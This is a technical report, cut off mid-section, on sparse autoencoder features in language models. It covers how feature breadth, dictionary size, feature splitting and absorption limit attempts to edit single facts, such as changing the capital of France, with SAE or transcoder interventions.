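# Broad and Specific Features in Sparse Autoencoders, and the Limits of Editing Facts with Them

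## What a feature is, and what it means to edit one fact

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of another network, usually a language model, using a few active units from a large dictionary. Researchers call these units features, and many respond to something a person can name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and found one feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for capital cities in general. The two differ in granularity, the range of inputs a feature responds to.

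Researchers can also raise or lower a feature's activation while the model runs, and the model's output often changes to match. This suggests that features could be used to change what a model has learned, down to a single fact. For example, someone might try to change a few features so that a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Rome" instead of "Paris", while everything else it has learned about France, Italy and capitals stays the same. Whether this works depends on how broad the features are and on what counts as editing a fact.

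### How a model carries activations through its layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the vector of token *i* after layer *l* as

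$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)},$$

where *a* is the contribution of attention and *m* that of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since each part only adds, the vector at any depth is the sum of all the earlier contributions. The usual name for this running sum is the residual stream.

Individual neurons, the entries in the MLP's middle stage, are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis would explain this. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. If the hypothesis is correct, the useful units for studying activations are directions, and an SAE is a way of finding them.

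### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

Let *x* be the activation vector at one layer and one token. An SAE with *F* features splits it up as

$$x = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i + \varepsilon(x).$$

The bias $b^{dec}$ is the same vector for every input. The number $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature *i*, and $d_i$ is the direction that this feature adds, one column of the decoder matrix. The error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the features fail to rebuild. The encoder computes the activations:

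$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i^{enc}).$$

Here $w_i$ is the feature's encoder vector, $b_i^{enc}$ sets how strong the match with *x* must be before the feature fires, and ReLU turns negative results into zero. Each feature has an encoder vector for detecting and a decoder vector for writing. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the decoder vector as the better guide to what a feature represents, because the encoder vector may reflect more than the signal of interest.

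Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss, averaged over many activations. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|\right],$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt vector, without the error. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activation, so that most features stay at zero on most tokens, and λ sets the balance between the two. The factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the decoder vector, closes a loophole: without it the SAE could make every activation tiny and every direction long, and escape the penalty with the reconstruction unchanged. No term refers to concepts, entities or facts. How broad a feature turns out to be is a by-product of what rebuilds activations cheaply.

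The penalty is known to make active features weaker than they should be, an effect called shrinkage. Newer designs often enforce sparsity in other ways. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two of them. A TopK SAE keeps only the *K* largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore be in the error term. If the model uses part of that remainder to recall a fact, editing the features will not change that part.

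### How features get their labels

Training an SAE produces directions that have index numbers but no names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number the SAE computes, from a concept, which is a description in words. A label is a claim that a feature matches a concept, and that claim can be wrong.

Researchers commonly label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline to automate this. They showed a language model 40 short excerpts per feature, with the activating tokens marked, and had it write a description. Another model then tried to use that description to tell activating texts from others. The choice of excerpts affected how broad a feature appeared.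 Descriptions based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature responded to, while descriptions based on all levels of activation were sometimes too broad to be informative. Similarly, the Golden Gate Bridge feature's strongest activations almost all refer to the bridge, but its weaker ones include similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks, so calling it an entity feature describes only its strongest activations.

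Labels can also come from a feature's effect on the model's output. One method multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score next tokens, to list the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. Another amplifies the feature and records which token scores change. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with labels based on activating texts. One feature fired on passages about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Neither the inputs nor the outputs alone would have given a good label. They also gave a judge model a feature's label and three sets of generated text, and asked it to choose the set that came from amplifying that feature. For SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B, a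 small open model, the judge chose correctly about 49% of the time with labels from activating texts and about 57% with labels from promoted tokens, where guessing would give 33%. Labels from activating texts were better at predicting which inputs would make a feature fire. For editing, the effect on output matters more, because a feature that fires reliably on "the capital of France" may still do little to promote "Paris".

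### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder architecture, but it takes an MLP's input and learns to reproduce the MLP's output. Its loss compares TC(*x*) with MLP(*x*), whereas an SAE's loss compares the rebuilt *x* with *x* itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) showed in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* why this helps explain the model's computation. Leaving attention aside, an earlier feature's contribution to a later one is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. That dot product is the same for every prompt. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

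Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained CLTs on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with the largest CLT trained on it, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. They use CLTs to draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence each other on a single prompt, and they group features with similar roles into supernodes.

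Researchers now disagree about how much transcoder features differ from plain neurons. For SAEs, Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features in their smallest dictionary had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron. These features make up a minority of each dictionary but about half of all feature activations in late layers. The remaining features varied more from one training run to the next. Transcoders had a clear advantage over neurons on narrow concepts. Out of 1,500 two-word phrases, they found a transcoder feature that fired on the phrase for about three quarters, but a neuron that did so for almost none.

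### Ways of changing a feature

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a feature's activation to zero. Clamping sets it to some chosen value α. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature by splitting *x* into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, changing one activation in the reconstruction, and adding the error back, at every token. Everything except the chosen feature cancels, and the new activation is

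$$x' = x + (\alpha - f_i(x))\, d_i.$$

Clamping thus moves the activation along a single direction, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already was. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to a transcoder, adding the decoded difference to the MLP's output. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introductory explainer, uses a simpler method that decodes the altered features and substitutes the result for the original activation. This method drops the error term, so it disturbs the model even when no feature has changed.

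Interventions usually have to be strong. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They typically needed values outside the range seen in ordinary text, and suspected this was because the intervention left unchanged the related features that would normally be active too. At around a hundred times the maximum, the output broke down into repetition. Ameisen and colleagues often multiplied a feature's activation by −1, where others would ablate it.

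Adding a direction means adding a fixed multiple of some vector to the activation, whatever the feature's current value. The vector can come from an SAE, or it can be the difference between the average activation on texts that contain a concept and the average on texts that do not. Which source works better depends on the comparison. Templeton and colleagues took seven features that they already knew steered well and built alternative vectors from one or two examples each, and only two of the alternatives worked. Peng and colleagues describe a larger test by another group, in which prompting and finetuning both outperformed SAE features at bringing a named concept into a response. Changing a known fact is the same kind of task, because the target is given in advance.

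Patching takes a value from one run of the model and inserts it into another. To find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues ran it on 1,000 factual prompts, then again with noise added to the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored vectors from the clean run to the noisy run, one at a time. Restoring the vector at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Features can also be patched, for example by recording their activations on a prompt about Italy and inserting them into a run on a prompt about France.

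All of these interventions act while the model runs and don't change its weights, the numbers set during training. Once an intervention stops, the model completes the sentence with "Paris" again, so a permanent edit has to change the weights.

### What counts as editing a fact

Work on editing treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the example of Paris, "is located in", France. In this report's running example, the subject is France, the relation is "capital" and the object is Paris. The edit replaces Paris with Rome. It works if the model gives the new answer, still gives it when the prompt is rephrased, and keeps its other facts unchanged. Testing this last condition, called specificity, requires at least two kinds of prompt.

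| Test | Example prompt | Before | After a successful edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer | The capital of France is | Paris | Rome |
| Rephrasing | France has its capital in the city of | Paris | Rome |
| Specificity, other subject | The capital of Germany is | Berlin | Berlin |
| Specificity, other relation | The official language of France is | French | French |

The tests come from Meng and colleagues, who built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements, to apply them. Their score for the first test is lenient because it only requires the new object to become more probable than the old one. Many methods fail the specificity test. When Meng and colleagues used ordinary finetuning to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases and in 88% of rephrasings. But on prompts about neighbouring subjects, the correct answer remained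 more probable only 40% of the time, down from 78% before the edit.

A neighbour in CounterFact is another subject with the same original object, such as Marseille for "Paris is located in". That definition doesn't work for capitals, because Paris is the capital of only one country, so the sensible neighbours are other countries. CounterFact also lacked prompts about the same subject under a different relation. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added them, which split specificity into the two rows of the table. Edits can also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that their method needs a separate edit for the reversed statement, so after an edit to France's capital, "Paris is the capital of" could still lead to "France".

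An intervention that turns "Paris" into "Rome" on one prompt has passed only the first test. An intervention that passed every test while switched on would have changed one attribute of France and left the others unchanged, which is a much stronger result, though still temporary.

### Three sizes of feature

A feature available for such an edit might represent a category, an entity or a single fact. Templeton and colleagues studied a prompt on which category and entity features worked together. Given "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model favours "Sacramento". They ablated the active features one at a time and measured how much each ablation reduced the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The capitals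 feature represents a category and the other four represent entities. None represents the fact that Sacramento is the capital of California. This evidence is thin, because they describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked and looked at only one layer.

The category feature for France would be the one for capitals, which also fires on Rabat and Tbilisi, so changing it could affect the capital of any country. An entity feature for France would probably resemble those Templeton and colleagues found for Rwanda, Canada and Belgium, which fire on descriptions of the country as well as its name. Changing it could affect the language and currency along with the capital. A feature that fired only for the capital of France would have the same scope as the edit, but a model may not have such a feature, or need one. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in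 New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. Whether an edit needs a feature specific to one fact or can use a combination of broader ones depends first on which features the dictionary contains.

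## When a dictionary gives one entity its own feature

A language model's training text mentions more people, places and things than even a large dictionary has features. Because of the SAE's training loss, whether one of them gets its own feature depends mainly on how often it appears in the SAE's training text and how much of the activation it accounts for.

### How much loss a feature saves

Suppose that every mention of a certain city adds a component of length *a* to the activation, at right angles to the directions of all existing features. If no feature represents this component, each mention adds $a^2$ to the squared error. Now add a feature that points in exactly this direction, has a decoder vector of length 1 and fires with activation *f* whenever the city comes up. Each mention then costs $(a-f)^2$ in error and $\lambda f$ in penalty. The total is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$,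 where it equals $\lambda a - \lambda^2/4$. The feature therefore saves

$$a^2 - \left(\lambda a - \frac{\lambda^2}{4}\right) = \left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

per mention. If the city comes up on a fraction *p* of tokens, the average saving per token is

$$S = p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2.$$

The gap of λ/2 between *f* and *a* is the shrinkage mentioned earlier. If a component is shorter than λ/2, a feature for it does not lower the training loss, no matter how often the city appears in the data.

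This example uses λ = 5, the value that Templeton and colleagues used for Claude 3 Sonnet. The other numbers are invented. One frequent city appears ten times per million tokens, and 50 rare cities each appear once per ten million tokens. Every mention of a city adds a component of length 8 that all the cities share and a component of length 6 unique to that city.

| Possible feature | Mentions per million tokens | Loss saved per mention | Loss saved per million tokens |
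|---|---|---|---|
| Cities in general | 15 | 30.25 | 454 |
| The frequent city | 10 | 12.25 | 122.5 |
| One rare city | 0.1 | 12.25 | 1.2 |

If the dictionary has room for only one of these features, the general one gives the lowest loss. The second to add would be the feature for the frequent city. A feature for a rare city reduces the loss by only a hundredth as much, and it competes for space with every other candidate, including features for grammar and computer code. Until the dictionary is large enough, the 50 rare cities share the general feature, and the differences between them go into the error term or a mixture of other features. A rare city could make up for its rarity only if its own component were much larger, with a length of 37.5 instead of 6.

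The example simplifies training. An SAE learns all its features at once, so the ranking shows which set of features gives the lowest loss, not the order in which the SAE learns them. The penalty is also lower when one feature represents both components of the frequent city than when two features fire together. This is one cause of feature absorption, which the next section covers.

### People, places and one bridge

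Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contain many features for single entities. The dictionary with 4 million features has separate features for Richard Feynman, Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. These features fire on the person's name, on descriptions of the person and on the historical context.

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the largest dictionary, with 34 million features. To check that it responds to the bridge and not just to the English words, Templeton and colleagues ran the model on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. In each language, it had a higher average activation than any other feature. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 of the feature's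 activations on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text), and the strong activations all received high grades. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably the feature fires when a text is about the bridge. They chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so its grades are weak evidence about a typical feature.

Even an entity with its own feature activates broader ones too. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were:

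- the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in many languages
- a feature for phrases that contain "Golden Gate"
- a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- a feature for the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

The smallest dictionary, with 1 million features, has a feature for popular tourist attractions that fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. This feature corresponds to the general city feature in the example above.

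Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature led the model to describe itself as that bridge. The smallest dictionary has a broader feature that responds to transit infrastructure in general, including trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Each result is a single demonstration of a change in what the model talks about. Neither tested whether clamping would change the model's answer to a factual question about the Golden Gate Bridge, such as when it opened.

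### How common an entity has to be

To find which entities have features, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the entity. A feature described as "mentions of mid-20th century physicists" would not count as a feature for Feynman, but adding "especially Richard Feynman" to the description would just barely qualify it. Some of the counted features are therefore broader than a single entity.

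Even in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. A missing feature therefore does not mean that the model lacks knowledge of the entity. Someone who wants to edit a fact about one of the other boroughs has no single feature in the dictionary for that borough.

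Whether an entity had its own feature depended largely on how often it was mentioned. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. The count was crude, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb. Even so, elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, while those mentioned rarely or not at all did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the frequency above which concepts tended to have a feature was similar in all four categories.

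The threshold can be estimated from the number of alive features in a dictionary, meaning those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many features in a large dictionary are dead, meaning that they never fired in that sample. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive features. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

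| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Alive features | Frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | slightly below 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones, so its threshold is only about 11 times lower. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features. Templeton and colleagues think they have probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than a complete set would contain. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training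 the model itself.

They speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, which holds that the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary with *N* alive features covers the *N* most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/*N*. That would explain why the threshold falls as the dictionary grows. However, the threshold would be close to 1/*N* itself only if the most common concept were present on nearly every token.

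The SAEs were trained on text very similar to the model's own training data, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether an entity's frequency matters in the model's training data or in the SAE's. In the formula for *S*, *p* is the frequency in the SAE's training text, so training an SAE on text rich in a subject should produce more features for that subject. But if an entity was rare in the model's training data, the model may represent it weakly, which would make *a* smaller.

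SAEs for other kinds of model show similar effects. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tested SAEs trained on image embeddings, the vectors that an image model produces. For bird photographs, the attribute "purple underparts" had no dedicated feature, which the paper attributes to the small number of photographs that show it. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary of only 12,288 features that includes one for the punk band The Ramones, alongside broad ones for music reviews and storm damage. Such a small dictionary may have room for so narrow a feature because each input was a whole sentence, and the example sentences came from a collection of Wikipedia articles, where a single band can fill many sentences.

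If the rule also holds for facts, features for single facts should be rarer than features for entities. Text about the capital of France is a small part of the text about France, so a feature for that fact would need a larger dictionary than a feature for the country, if it appeared at all. Some work on editing weights still treats features as specific to single facts.

### Feature splitting

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace one broad feature, a pattern called feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Because each dictionary was trained separately, they identified the split by comparing decoder directions. The narrower features have directions close to that of the broad feature, and their meanings are related.

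In the worked example, the smallest dictionary represents what mentions of San Francisco have in common, and the larger ones also have room for the differences between them. In the largest dictionary, features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco, are near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite National Park are farther away, and features for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are farther still. The divisions do not always match those a person would make. For example, two features in the largest dictionary both fire on descriptions of places in San Francisco and on the city's phone numbers.

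Larger dictionaries also have features that did not split off from features in smaller ones. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood, but Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest features in the smallest dictionary.

Related features can also share one concept within a single dictionary. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which uses SAEs to study the personas of AI assistants, puts the average at about 1.5 to 3 features per concept, based on earlier measurements of open dictionaries. If 2.5 features share a concept, each may fire on only 40% of the relevant texts, so the paper's test for whether a feature is characteristic of a word requires it to fire only that often, rather than nearly every time.

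Because of splitting, a feature's breadth depends partly on the dictionary as well as the model. Someone who wanted to suppress everything about San Francisco could change one feature in the smallest dictionary but might need to change all eleven in the largest. They would have a better chance of changing the model's output about one part of the city with the largest dictionary, but would first have to find the right feature among several similar ones.

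### Coverage in newer open dictionaries

Anthropic has not released the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, so most other researchers use open ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a large set of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, the SAEs on the residual stream come in four sizes, from about 16,000 to about 1 million features. If the rule from Claude 3 Sonnet held here and every feature were alive, a concept would need to appear about once in 16,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature in the smallest size, and about once in a million tokens in the largest.

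That rule may not carry over exactly, because these SAEs train with a different loss. The basic version that McDougall and colleagues describe adds a fixed penalty λ for each active feature, however strongly it activates. A feature can then reconstruct its component in full, which reduces the loss by $a^2 - \lambda$ per mention. Multiplying by *p* still favours frequent concepts. The version they used for training adjusts λ to keep the number of active features near a target, and adds a second penalty on features that fire very often, which works against the broadest features.

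There seems to be no published count of how many cities, people or elements have their own features in Gemma Scope 2. The model card for one of the sets, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, generally recommends the two middle sizes, with about 65,000 and 262,000 features. Both are smaller than the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, so many entities that the Gemma models can describe probably lack a feature of their own. The model card refers readers to Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, for an idea of what each size contains.

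Some designs show the effect of dictionary size within a single dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, for example, trains nested dictionaries, so the first few features must reconstruct the activation without the rest. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a release of such SAEs for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, uses unusually small inner dictionaries to make the most frequent features easier to study.

### Features for known and unknown entities

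A few SAE features respond to many different entities, depending on whether the model can recall facts about them. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found these features in Google's Gemma 2 models using the original Gemma Scope SAEs. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for attributes of each, such as a film's director or a city's country. They counted an entity as known if the model gave at least two correct attributes and as unknown if every answer was wrong, and they discarded the rest. Lucky guesses could put some entities in the wrong group.

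They then looked at which features fired on the last token of each name. For feature *j* and entity type *t*, the score for detecting known entities is

$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t},$$

where each *f* is the fraction of entities in that group on which the feature fires. A feature that fired on every known player and no unknown one would score 1 for players. The score for detecting unknown entities is the same difference reversed. To find general features, Ferrando and colleagues ranked each one by its lowest score across the four types. They excluded any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens, since it would not be specific to names.

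The top features separated known from unknown entities across all four types. The known-entity feature fired on "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fired on the invented names "Wilson Brown", "Anthon" and "20 Angry Men". On the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features fired more often and the known-entity features less often. The most general features were in the middle layers. Features in early layers were more tied to one type and separated known from unknown entities less well.

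The frequency argument fits these features well. Each known city may be rare, but known entities as a group are common, so a feature for the whole group reduces loss on far more tokens than a feature for any one member.

Ferrando and colleagues tested what the features do by steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs trained on the base model. They added the feature's direction, scaled to about twice the length of a typical activation, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's message. They used 100 questions about unknown entities for each entity type. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model refuse to answer almost every time. It also made the model refuse to say where LeBron James was born. Raising the known-entity feature made the model refuse slightly less often than normal, and in one example it invented a birth date for Wilson Brown.

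They also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature, and refusals fell sharply. Unlike steering, this change is permanent, but it alters a general behaviour and does not teach the model any new facts. Results in the larger Gemma 2 9B and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

The effect seems to come partly from attention. Some attention heads in later layers copy attributes from the entity's last token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and these heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to the name, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature with ten random ones to check whether any strong intervention would have the same effect. The known-entity feature raised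 attention significantly more than all ten random features in both Gemma 2 models and seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature lowered it significantly more than all ten in Llama and nine in Gemma 2 2B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B.

A feature of this kind affects whether the model recalls an entity's attributes in general, rather than any particular one. If the unknown-entity feature works for countries as it does for cities, raising it on "France" might replace "Paris" with a refusal, but it would not steer the model toward "Rome".

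## How broad and narrow features share the same content

A dictionary large enough to have a feature for Paris will usually have one for capital cities too. Paris is a capital, so both features should fire on its name. But the training loss often favours a dictionary in which the broader feature does not fire in some of the cases it appears to cover, and a narrower feature adds the missing content. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

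Features of different breadth overlap in other ways too. Researchers have broken narrow features into broader parts, and have found groups of features that divide up a continuous quantity such as the year. All of these studies tested only SAEs. Transcoders may have the same problems because they train with a similar sparsity penalty.

### Why a capital-city feature can stop firing on Paris

Suppose a model represents "capital city" with a direction *c* and "Paris" with a direction *p*, both of length 1 and at right angles. If we ignore whatever is unique to other capitals, the activation is *c* on Rabat or Tbilisi and *c* + *p* on Paris. Two different dictionaries can rebuild these activations perfectly.

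| | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction the capital-city feature adds | *c* | *c* |
| Where the capital-city feature fires | every capital | every capital except Paris |
| Direction the Paris feature adds | *p* | *c* + *p* |
| Active features on another capital | 1 | 1 |
| Active features on Paris | 2 | 1 |

If a text mentions capitals 100 times and ten of those mentions are of Paris, the first dictionary uses 110 activations and the second uses 100. The reconstruction is equally good, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. The capital-city feature can stay inactive on Paris if it has a suitable encoder vector, such as *c* − *p*. This vector's dot product with *c* is 1, so the feature fires on other capitals, but its dot product with *c* + *p* is 0, so the feature doesn't fire on Paris.

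Chanin and colleagues proved that the loss falls steadily on the way from the first dictionary to the second. Let δ be the degree of absorption, so that the Paris feature adds *p* + δ*c* and the capital-city feature fires on Paris with activation 1 − δ. If Paris comes up on a fraction $q_P$ of tokens and other capitals on a fraction $q_O$, the average total activation is

$$q_P(2 - \delta) + q_O.$$

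This is lowest at δ = 1, which is full absorption. The penalty in the proof depends only on the activations, but the one Templeton and colleagues used also multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder vector. Although the absorbing Paris feature has a longer vector, of length √2, absorption still lowers the penalty on Paris from 2λ to about 1.41λ.

The previous section's example gives the same result. Separate features for the frequent city's two components, of lengths 8 and 6, save (8 − 2.5)² + (6 − 2.5)² = 42.5 per mention. A single feature for both represents a component of length 10 and saves (10 − 2.5)² = 56.25.

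Real concepts rarely imply each other so strictly. "Paris", for example, can also refer to Paris Hilton or a town in Texas. Chanin and colleagues explored such cases by training tiny SAEs on artificial data with four known directions. When the four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one exactly. When a narrow direction occurred only alongside a broader one, the SAE absorbed the broader one. When the narrow direction occurred by itself 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the broad feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present. A TopK-style SAE has no penalty on activation, but it also absorbed the broader direction, because its number of active features is limited and absorption frees one of them to reconstruct something else.

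### How often SAEs absorb first letters

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in Gemma-2-2B using words that start with a given letter, a broad concept whose members they could list with certainty. They gave the model a few completed examples followed by a line such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation on "dog". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one direction in the activations, and compared it with the SAE feature whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe.

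No SAE feature classified words as well as the probes did. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features at layer 3, one feature appeared to represent "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could name its first letter. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's as the main S feature's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

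Ablating the SAE's "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Chanin and colleagues then removed the S direction from this feature and ablated what was left, which had no significant effect. The model was therefore using information about the letter S contained in the "short" feature.

They defined the absorption rate as the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. To count as absorbed, a word had to meet three conditions:

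- none of the main features for its letter fired
- the feature whose ablation did most harm to the answer had a direction at least slightly similar to the probe
- that feature's effect was well ahead of any other's

This definition misses cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several narrow features jointly encode the letter, so it probably gives an underestimate. It also works only up to layer 17, because after that attention has already moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and changing the activation on the word itself has little effect.

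Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of open ones for Gemma-2-2B and SAEs trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models. SAEs with wider dictionaries or fewer active features had more of it. Changing the number of active features did not solve the problem. When few features were active, the first-letter features were precise but missed many words. Increasing the number helped them catch more words, but they also fired on wrong ones.

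In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) later applied the same kind of test at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token (here 40) instead of the number on each token.

Absorption may be unusually bad for spelling, because every word implies its first letter and very many narrow features could absorb it. Neither group measured absorption for capital cities or any other category of entity.

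### How absorption affects an edit

Suppose someone ablates the capital-city feature to stop a model from treating Paris as a capital. If the Paris feature has absorbed *c*, the capital-city feature is already at zero on "Paris", so the ablation does nothing there, though it still affects Rabat and Tbilisi. Clamping the capital-city feature to a high value would add *c* to the activation on "Paris" a second time. Ablating the Paris feature would remove both *c* and *p*. No change to a single feature would remove *c* alone. That would require subtracting the direction itself, much as Chanin and colleagues did with the S direction.

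Chanin and colleagues also tried a simple edit with first-letter features. They set the feature for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its usual level on words that start with that letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the edit often replaced the old letter with the new one. Smaller dictionaries, with about 16,000 features, worked better than those with about 65,000. These results are averages, and the edit succeeded completely on some words but had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, although they did not check whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

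This closely parallels replacing Paris with Rome, and it shows why an edit needs testing on the exact entity it targets. A feature can have a good label, convincing top examples and a strong effect on most capitals, yet be inactive on the capital being edited.

### Breaking narrow features into broader parts

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical units, a unique and complete set of indivisible features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025).

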